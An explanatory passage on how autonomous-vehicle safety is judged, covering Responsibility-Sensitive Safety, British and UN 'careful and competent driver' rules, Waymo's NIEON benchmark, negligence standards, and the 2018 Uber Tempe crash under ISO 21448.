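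RSS similarly lets a car assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance. Without this assumption, the car would need enough room to stop if the one ahead swerved at the last moment and revealed a stationary vehicle. At 30 metres per second, that would take a gap of about 45 metres even with very strong braking, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider unrealistic on a motorway. If the assumption is false and the following car crashes, they concede that there may be nobody clearly responsible, because the car that swerved behaved improperly but wasn't in the crash.

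### Who chooses the values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that regulators should set the parameters, because these values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. Setting them involves social choice as well as physics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS separates assertive from aggressive driving, and that this distinction depends on what a society accepts. Mobileye agrees that the values may differ from place to place. One country could require larger gaps, while another could put more weight on fitting in with traffic, just as countries set their own speed limits.

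Intel offered RSS as a starting point for an industry agreement, according to Mobileye's *RSS Explained*. IEEE, an engineers' association, issued the technical standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. For a set of common scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the idea with the question of whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian beside the road to jump into traffic at any moment, or would go by what experience makes "reasonably foreseeable".

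The standard does not set a value for every assumption. In the dry-road example, a developer who assumes that the car ahead can brake at up to 6 m/s² would keep 48 metres away, while one who assumes 10 m/s² would keep 61.5 metres away. A regulator could ask the first developer for evidence that cars rarely brake harder than 6 m/s², which is more useful than arguing about whether the car "drives safely". But the standard does not specify how rare harder braking must be.

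Developers can get some of the values from data. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenarios and expressed the assumptions as numerical limits on other road users' movements. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on finding and checking such values (IEEE, 2024). *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting traffic, estimates limits on braking and acceleration from recorded journeys instead of setting them in advance, partly to avoid excessive caution.

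Data are good evidence of how hard cars brake on wet roads but worse evidence of how much risk to accept. Many of the American drivers whom Beale and Ali studied followed less than 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, so a developer who adjusted the formula's parameters to match those drivers would again be copying their habits.

### Caution in dense traffic

Other drivers tend to move into a large gap, and the car then has to drop back to restore it. Large gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 20 metres per second, a lane with 56.5-metre gaps carries about 1,170 cars an hour. With 22-metre gaps it carries about 2,670, and with the wet-road gap of 92 metres only about 740.

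Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give two goals of RSS equal weight: being useful and matching how people understand the duty of care. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. To avoid excessive caution, they choose moderate values. They also argue that a computer can keep shorter gaps because it can respond faster and brake more effectively than a person.

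However, a shorter gap depends more on the car's performance. If a car keeps the 22-metre distance but brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 6 because the road is slipperier than its software assumes, and the car ahead brakes at 8, the rear car hits it at about 27 mph. In the dry-road example, each extra tenth of a second of response time also adds 3.3 metres to the safe distance. Such delays are a concern for the systems in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), which depend on a network because they run some driving functions on computers outside the car.

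Another complaint is that the rule takes effect abruptly. At 57 metres the car need do nothing, but at 56 it must soon brake at 4 m/s² or more, which could surprise the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) generalised the formula in *Vision Zero* to let a car brake gently at first, which requires a longer gap. With no response time, a car in the dry-road example would need 25 metres if it braked at 4 m/s² immediately, and 44 if it took two seconds to build up to that braking. They designed this version to help human drivers, and estimated that it could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. The estimate assumes that failures such as undetected cars affect fewer than one dangerous situation in 100.

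### When the car misperceives the scene

The proof also assumes that the car has measured the position and speed of everything around it correctly. A car that fails to detect a lorry will calculate its safe distance from the next vehicle it does detect instead. IEEE 2846 leaves perception errors out of its scope and does not guarantee overall safety, according to IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the web page of the group that wrote the standard.

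RSS can be extended to handle small measurement errors. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version in which an action must be safe in every scene that fits the sensor data at a chosen level of confidence. If the car measures a gap of 60 metres with an error of up to 5 metres, it must act as if the gap were 55 metres. In the dry-road example, it would then have to brake, although the true gap may well be long enough.

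For objects that the car misses altogether, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy. They propose three separate perception systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous, so that at least two must be wrong for the car to make a mistake. Let p be the highest probability, per hour, that any one system misses a real danger, and also the highest probability that it reports a false one. Let c be the factor by which two systems fail together more often than they would by chance. The probability of a mistake by the combined system is then at most

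6cp²

If each system fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent (c = 1), the result is 0.6 mistakes per billion hours, which meets the target of one. Engineers could test each system on about 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion.

The argument is weakest in the value it assumes for c. If fog or an unusual object made joint failures 100 times as common as expected by chance, the bound would be 60 times the target. The recordings can't rule this out, because by the 3/n rule, 100,000 hours without a joint failure show only that the rate is below three per 100,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors tend to fail in different ways. In bad weather, a camera may miss an object while lidar detects one that isn't there. This is plausible, but extrapolating from 100,000 hours to a billion depends on it.

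Mobileye now treats perception and driving decisions separately. It measures perception, which concerns matters of fact such as whether there was a car ahead, by the average time between failures. For matters of judgement, such as whether the car should have yielded, it uses RSS and aims for no crashes caused by the car's decisions. This division is sensible, but passengers and pedestrians are exposed to both kinds of failure.

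### Blame and harm

RSS assesses whether a car is to blame for a collision, not how much harm it does. Suppose two cars approach a crowded kerb where the pedestrians have a red light. One keeps to 30 mph and the other slows to 20 mph. If somebody steps out 15 metres ahead, the slower car can typically stop in time, since it needs about 12 metres, but the faster car needs 23. Under RSS neither car is responsible, even though the faster one hits the pedestrian.

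A car can also be in repeated crashes without being blamed for any of them. Under the responsibility rule, a front car has responded properly as long as it doesn't brake harder than B, so a robotaxi that often braked for no reason at just under B would never be responsible for the rear-end collisions that followed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' full scheme does cover this case, because it counts braking for a nonexistent danger as a safety-critical perception mistake.

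RSS may also miss a danger that arises between two other road users, because it considers them one at a time. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did not slow down for the likely collision between the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the following and cutting-in rules would not have required it to. None of the five rules is about floods, either. The Waymo in San Antonio could have kept a safe distance from every other vehicle and still ended up in the creek.

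Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* predicts that cars using RSS would be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the human rate. Even if that were correct, it wouldn't show how many accidents they would be in, or how many people would be hurt.

Mobileye's main reply is that a car can guarantee only its own conduct. The fifth rule also requires the car to make up for other people's mistakes when it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. Mobileye adds that the safest possible car would drive very slowly down every residential street in case a child on an electric bike rode out suddenly, which no human driver does. Society already accepts some risk in exchange for mobility, and the company wants regulators to define how much is acceptable.

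This is a good argument against demanding that a car never be in a crash, but a weaker one for judging cars by blame alone, since a regulator can also count injuries. Test developers also have reason to use more than one standard of blame. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that generates dangerous behaviour by another car, then replays it with a reference driver in place of the system under test to determine whether that system was at fault. The method's main reference is a model that brakes by degrees, as human drivers do, instead of switching between "safe" and "unsafe". It uses RSS only as a secondary check.

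Mobileye has itself added a measure of results, the average time between failures. According to aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, a later paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues requires that this time be at least as long as for human drivers and that the system take no unreasonable risks. The company supplying the system must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. This requires less of regulators than the 2017 proposal did, because a company can disclose its parameters without anyone else approving them.

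### RSS on the road

RSS remains part of Mobileye's self-driving system. *MaaS and robotaxis at scale*, which Mobileye published in June 2026, describes RSS as one of two safety frameworks behind the company's robotaxi technology. The other includes an independent layer of software that monitors and validates each driving decision. According to Mobileye (2026), more than 60% of Germany's valid permits for testing Level 4 vehicles are for vehicles with its system. The company plans to start its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027.

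In March 2026, the German certification body TÜV SÜD completed a year-long review and formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system under European Union rules. The review covered the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities (Mobileye, 2026), but didn't test whether the distances in RSS are long enough. Testing that would require a record of how often cars using RSS come closer than the formula allows, how often other drivers brake harder than B, and what happens when they do. As of early December, Mobileye does not appear to have published such a record.

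## The "careful and competent driver" in British and United Nations rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a formula whose values regulators must still choose, whereas Britain has started with a verbal standard that officials now have to make testable. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The human in such a comparison is a reference driver, a described or modelled person whose driving serves as the benchmark.

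A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its designers intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle passes, and must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft of that statement on 17 June 2026, in *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026).

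The Act sets two aims for the statement. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The minister must also report every year on how far the vehicles' performance fits the principles.

### Choosing the benchmark

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the subject. They proposed three possible standards for an automated vehicle:

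1. to match the safety of a competent and careful driver
2. to match the safety of a driver who is never to blame for a crash
3. to be safer on the whole than an average driver.

A car can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that drunk, tired or distracted people drive 10% of all miles and crash ten times as often as everyone else. If careful drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is 1.9. A car with a rate of 1.5 would be safer than the average driver but would crash 50% more often than a careful one. The second standard depends on blame, as RSS does, so it would not count crashes that other people caused.

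Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer, so the Commissions left the choice to the government. When ministers proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the technology could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

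The department later commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the phrase, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average, but they often found it ambiguous. One participant suggested using the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

The Act would have allowed a higher standard, but the draft sets the minimum at "equivalent". The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that setting one would add to international requirements and delay any safety benefits the cars bring. It also cites Waymo's American crash record as evidence that such cars can already do better than average drivers. But research by DG Cities found that requiring more than careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support.

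The argument about delay has some merit, but the argument about definition is weaker, because the department also reports that its 2025 call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent". Respondents instead described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and gave many of the same examples for the higher standard.

### The ten draft principles

The department sorted the behaviours into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. It then added principles for matters specific to automated vehicles. Under the draft, a self-driving vehicle should:

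1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks
2. stay under control at all times, even in unexpected events
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones
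8. interact safely with the emergency services and respond to instructions from authorised officials
9. drive itself only within its design limits, and have a strategy for when it may exceed them
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The sixth principle would rule out Koopman and Widen's hypothetical technology, which halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. The eighth covers the police hand signals that led to one of Waymo's recalls in November. Together the principles cover most of the driving failures seen in American cities.

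They are much less specific about what counts as a pass. The fourth requires a car to adjust its driving to the conditions and "maintain safe margins". The Waymo in San Antonio did adjust by slowing down, but then drove into the flood. An assessor would surely fail it, but would have to know already that slowing down isn't enough when water may be too deep.

The tenth principle is the most useful one for developers who train software on human driving. Under it, any data from human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers who obey the rules and are neither impaired nor distracted. Ordinary American recordings would meet neither requirement. Even British recordings would need filtering. A developer who removed every trip with some speeding might have few trips left, and those might come disproportionately from congested roads, where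 nobody could speed.

The department left out several suggestions. It treats the ability to drive without human monitoring as implicit, and prefers to deal with cyber security and explainability elsewhere. It also excluded seat belts, passenger wellbeing, software updates and participation in investigations because other parts of the regulatory system can manage them. This is reasonable for seat belts, but the principles concern the vehicle, and the San Francisco blackout showed that a fleet can overwhelm the people meant to help it even when each car behaves acceptably. Whether British rules prevent that will depend largely on how operators are licensed, which the Act covers separately.

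### Behaviour instead of a crash rate

Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this for now because Britain has no large self-driving fleet, so pilots would produce too little evidence. Suppose careful drivers injure somebody once every million miles. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need three million miles without an injury to show that its cars were no worse. A pilot with 50 cars, each covering 30,000 miles a year, would take two years to cover that distance.

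The benchmark is also hard to set. Crash rates differ between kinds of road, official statistics miss some collisions, and some police forces have had trouble with their data. A crash record also comes too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise the first cars.

Authorities can examine driving behaviour beforehand. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle certification agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, which they intend to use first for commercial pilot schemes. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering something similar for automated lane keeping, with a careful and competent driver defined as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. This definition is a clear improvement on the phrase alone, because an authority can find such people and watch them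 drive.

However, the department also assumes that if vehicles behave correctly in assessment, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This doesn't follow, because an examiner may see a car handle a hundred junctions well without seeing it meet the arrangement of cones that it would misread. Crash statistics would eventually reveal some such failures, so the annual monitoring matters more than its place in the background of the draft suggests.

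The consultation closed on 9 September. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supports the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation". As of early December, the government does not appear to have published its own response or a final statement. Local authorities may apply other criteria. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers congestion, accessibility and emergency services among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services.

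### The United Nations regulation

The department made this choice partly because a new United Nations regulation uses almost the same phrase. The regulation requires an automated driving system (ADS) to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved it on 24 June 2026, along with amendments to around 90 older regulations, some of which were written as if every vehicle had controls for a driver.

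The UN regulation is not yet in force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives an expected wait of about a month, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent governments a notice giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the text will take effect as UN Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027.

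The forum produced two versions because countries regulate cars differently. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and that they recognise each other's approvals. The parallel global technical regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, and each country decides whether and how to use it. China is already drafting national rules with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

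Both versions rely mostly on process. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from first design until the vehicles leave service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global version, describes regular internal and external audits of that system. The manufacturer also tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and must show that the simulations are credible. It presents the evidence in a safety case. After launch, it must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns.

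The requirements for driving itself are brief and sometimes absolute. In the draft that Sidley quotes, the ADS "shall not cause a collision", and it must reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The requirements include no numerical performance thresholds.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade association, told NHTSA that the comparison with a competent and careful driver "lacks objective measurement criteria". It also objected to absolute requirements, arguing that no vehicle can be guaranteed never to cause a collision, because sensors can be obscured. It would prefer a standard of unreasonable risk, but that standard, like ISO 26262, would leave somebody else to choose the threshold.

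Under the global version, a vehicle should remain stationary after a collision until a "road safety agent" directs it to move. The Alliance objects that in parts of America such a person may take a long time to arrive. That is a serious objection for a car stopped on a dark freeway, but the rule would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the woman on 5th Street.

The phrase "competent and careful" needed its own guidance. In May, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it, with allowance for national differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A later draft, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows approaches that use a reference driver, assess behaviour, or do both, and does not presume that any is better. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation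 document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026), some weeks after the regulation is expected to take effect.

This flexibility suits an immature technology, but two manufacturers could meet the same standard while measuring their vehicles against quite different imagined drivers. An approval authority will need enough expertise to notice when a manufacturer has chosen a driver who is easy to match.

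Governments have begun work on a second phase. The October working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include a European Commission proposal for emergency recovery plans when a whole fleet fails, which would address the kind of trouble Waymo had in the blackout. Japan raised the difficulty of examining systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. The Commission also presented research on measures that could warn of danger before crashes accumulate. In a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance, meaning that a randomly chosen crash would look more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

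### A model driver for a car cutting in

An older UN rule, Regulation 157, describes a reference driver in numbers. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways and similar roads.

Some of its requirements are defined without reference to a hypothetical driver. The regulation as first published, according to the copy on the legal search service Lexploria, sets a minimum following distance for each speed. At 60 km/h (37 mph), the car must stay 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. With the dry-road values used earlier, the RSS formula would require 44 metres at that speed, or 17 metres with the faster response and stronger braking.

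In situations that the specific requirements don't cover, the system must minimise risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex, listed in the MarkLines copy as guidance on critical traffic disturbances, describes such a driver in three situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or a car ahead brakes.

In the cut-in, the driver starts paying attention when the other car's centre has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander about that much. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver treats the cut-in as dangerous only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds.

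Let w be the closing speed, r the total delay before braking (1.15 seconds), τ the time braking takes to build up, and A the full braking rate. If the other car keeps its speed, the gap needed to avoid it is

d = w(r + τ/2) + w²/(2A) − Aτ²/24

This holds if w is at least Aτ/2, or about 2.3 metres per second. The last term is small and comes from the gradual build-up of braking.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) and another car moves in front of it at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The closing speed is 5 metres per second, so the model driver needs a gap of at least 8.8 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is 9.5 metres, the automated car must avoid the collision too. If it is 8 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 8 mph, so the comparison with this driver alone does not require the automated car to avoid the collision.

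A computer that started braking after 0.3 seconds would need only 4.5 metres. The benchmark does not reward systems for avoiding cut-ins between 4.5 and 8.8 metres or penalise them for failing to.

The model also assumes good grip. If rain halved the braking rate, the driver would need 10.5 metres, and the cut-in at 9.5 metres would become a collision that the reference driver couldn't prevent. So a benchmark of this kind can become more lenient as conditions get worse. A careful person would already have left a larger gap in the rain, but the model covers only what the driver does after the other car starts to move across.

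The same omission matters on a dry road. A careful driver may notice that a car in the next lane is catching up with a lorry and ease off in case the car pulls out. If that reduces the closing speed from 5 to 3 metres per second, the necessary gap falls from 8.8 to 4.8 metres. Easing off early therefore reduces the gap almost as much as the computer's faster reactions, which bring it down to 4.5 metres.

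The fuzzy safety model, an alternative, represents this kind of anticipation. It rates danger by degrees and brakes gently while the danger is still moderate. Regulators later added it to Regulation 157 as a second reference. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), a simulation study, shows how much the choice of driver model can matter. A simple model of the regulation's minimum requirement collided in 349 of 3,620 cut-ins, and an RSS model collided in 266. The minimum-requirement model failed a test based on time to collision about 14 times as often as the RSS model. Both the minimum-requirement model and the competent and careful model also braked too late when the car ahead slowed down, because neither took that car's deceleration into account.

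Avoiding collisions and leaving comfortable margins are different skills, and a test can score them separately. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 simulated cut-in tests of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, which passed with no collisions. A scale based on time to collision classed 98 of the runs as "ultra-conservative", while a scale based on the gap between vehicles classed only 20 that way and 36 as normal. Both measures of caution are sensible, so a regulator who wants to define "careful" numerically has to decide which one fits the word.

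### A driver who never looks away

Waymo built its own reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). This driver has human reactions but is sober, awake and looking in the right direction when trouble begins. No real person is like that all the time, so NIEON is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

The response time comes from data on real drivers whose eyes were on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make the benchmark stricter or easier by changing the model's parameters. One parameter is the intercept, a fixed part of the response time. The model then adds the time the situation takes to become clear. A larger intercept makes the reference driver respond later, and at 30 mph a car travels 1.3 metres in each extra tenth of a second. Waymo uses a smaller intercept for conflicts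 with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles, so its cars are compared with a faster driver when they might hit someone in this group.

In 2022, Waymo compared this driver, NIEON, with its own software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Each replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

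The result is impressive evidence about one skill, but the difference in crashes prevented was only one in eight, in a small sample. Both drivers in the study faced conflicts that somebody else had started, so it couldn't show whether Waymo's software would start conflicts itself, for example by driving past a school bus. The cars and software have also changed a great deal since.

The idea has remained more useful than those figures. The Department for Transport mentions an operator that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who doesn't get tired or distracted, and suggests that this driver may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions. Under the UN guidance, a developer could use a reference driver of this kind as one approach, but would still have to justify its parameters, because a NIEON that reacts more slowly is easier to outperform.

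Applying NIEON also requires a starting point, the moment when an attentive person could first have recognised the conflict. That moment is fairly clear when a car runs a red light, but in the 5th Street crash in San Francisco it might be when the pedestrian paused in the Nissan's lane, when the Nissan hit her, or when she fell in front of the Cruise car. An attentive driver might have slowed down in time if they had started responding at the first of these moments, but hardly any human could have stopped if they had started at the last.

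### A reasonable driver in court

Koopman and Widen, in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), propose judging automated vehicles one crash at a time. Negligence law requires a human driver to take the care that a reasonable person would. They would place the same duty on the "computer driver" and hold the manufacturer liable for any breach. If a reasonable human would have avoided the crash, the computer driver would be negligent. A good average record would be no defence, just as a human driver with a long record of careful driving is still liable for running a red light.

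Their proposal could make it easier for injured people to prove a claim. Video of the car running the light may be enough in a negligence claim, whereas a claim about a defective product may need experts to find a fault in the software and suggest a better design.

In the Cruise case, a court might find that a reasonable driver would also have hit the woman, but the court could hardly excuse the dragging that followed.

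The standard is less useful to an engineer who has to choose a braking distance now. Courts deal with crashes after they happen, and jurors who know that a crash occurred may overestimate how obvious the danger was. Near misses rarely reach court. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 24 times with no reported collision, so there might have been nobody to bring a claim under this approach.

A standard based on a reasonable human driver also requires less than a machine can do. A computer could have braked in time when the woman landed in the Cruise car's lane, but failing to do so would not breach a standard limited to human performance. Koopman and Widen treat the absence of negligence as only one of several conditions for acceptable safety. This is sensible because a regulator can require faster reactions separately.

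### When nobody has described the driver

All these benchmarks need someone to work out what the human driver would have done. For a cut-in, engineers have plenty of recordings and can debate differences of tenths of a second. But Regulation 157 doesn't specify how its model driver would respond to a flooded road. A developer could add a rule to turn round at deep water, but most of the work is thinking of floods in the first place.

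A standard described in words can cover more situations than a formal model. Hogan, who had never heard of a traffic break, saw a patrol car weaving across the freeway and slowed down. A court or an examiner could say with some confidence that a careful driver would do the same, without a model of traffic breaks. The British approach and Koopman and Widen's share this advantage, but they rely on the assessor's judgement, which the car's software can't use.

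The comparison can also fail because an autonomous vehicle and a human driver have different abilities. After a collision, a careful driver gets out and looks under the car, which a robotaxi can't do. Somebody has to decide what a careful driver would do if they couldn't leave their seat but could call for help by radio, and there are no recordings of drivers in that situation. The dark traffic lights in San Francisco raise a similar difficulty, because a careful human driver's behavior doesn't show how a fleet should share its remote staff.

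Careful people sometimes disagree, as the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed did about crossing a solid line to overtake a cyclist. If 60% of driving examiners would pass a car for overtaking and 40% would fail it, two examiners chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time, and the car's result would depend heavily on which examiner assessed it. If 95% of examiners agreed, two chosen at random would disagree about 10% of the time.

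Before testing any cars, an authority could measure how much examiners agree by showing a panel of them the same scenes. Where nearly all agree, the scene can have a right answer. Where they disagree, the authority could accept either choice and assess how safely the car carries it out, or ask lawmakers to settle the rule. However, the panel can judge only scenes that somebody has anticipated, and a car on a public road will meet others.

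## The Tempe crash and the standards for unforeseen situations

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but nothing in the car seems to have broken, which helps explain why engineers have written further standards alongside it.

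### The crash on Mill Avenue

It was 9:58 p.m., and the street lights were on. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph under software control, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its previous positions.

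The woman's class changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
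| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from the observed movement of someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian.

A correct prediction would have made the crash easy to avoid. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in time by braking fairly gently, at 2.7 m/s².

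The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake, to 7 m/s², and how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber was worried about false alarms, and that the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

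The one-second delay has drawn attention, but the limits on braking mattered too. If the car had braked immediately within those limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

The operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

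Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### A working system that is inadequate

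The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It discarded the woman's previous positions and delayed braking because Uber had designed it to, so these were not malfunctions under ISO 26262. It is less clear whether the system's changing classifications of her were malfunctions, since nobody intended them. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that ISO 26262 applies to inadequate components but does not yet cover AI-based ones well enough.

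ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers them explicitly. Uber's system was inadequate in both its specification, which had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and its performance, which was too poor to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. Such weaknesses lead to dangerous behaviour only under a "triggering condition", in this case a woman walking a bicycle across the road at night.

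ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles it safely | Engineers must assess the risk and reduce it |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has thought of it, but the car would cope | Engineers must find it, or show that the remaining risk is low enough |

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. For this scenario at least, the changes enabled the car to handle a known hazard.

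Whether the hazard was unknown before the crash depends on how broadly the scenario is described. A person crossing the road was a known scenario. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, which Uber's training prepared them for. But the designers may not have realised what would happen if the software kept changing its classification of such a person, so a scenario that includes the bicycle and the changing classifications may have been unknown. The four areas are useful for planning, but a team can make its list of unknowns look shorter by describing scenarios more broadly.

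According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Counting hazardous scenarios isn't sufficient for this, because a single common one may pose more risk than a hundred rare ones.

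Developers must also allow for conditions that tend to occur together. Suppose somebody crosses in front of the car outside a crosswalk once every 1,000 miles, and the software misclassifies one pedestrian in 100. If the two were unrelated, the car would have one dangerous encounter every 100,000 miles. But if both happen mostly at night, the software might misclassify one in ten of the people who cross this way, which would mean a dangerous encounter every 10,000 miles.

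*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no target for it. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the standard also defines "hazard" and "triggering condition" in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which it explains only by referring back to those two terms. Two careful teams could therefore count different numbers of hazards in the same recordings.

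### A safety case for the whole vehicle

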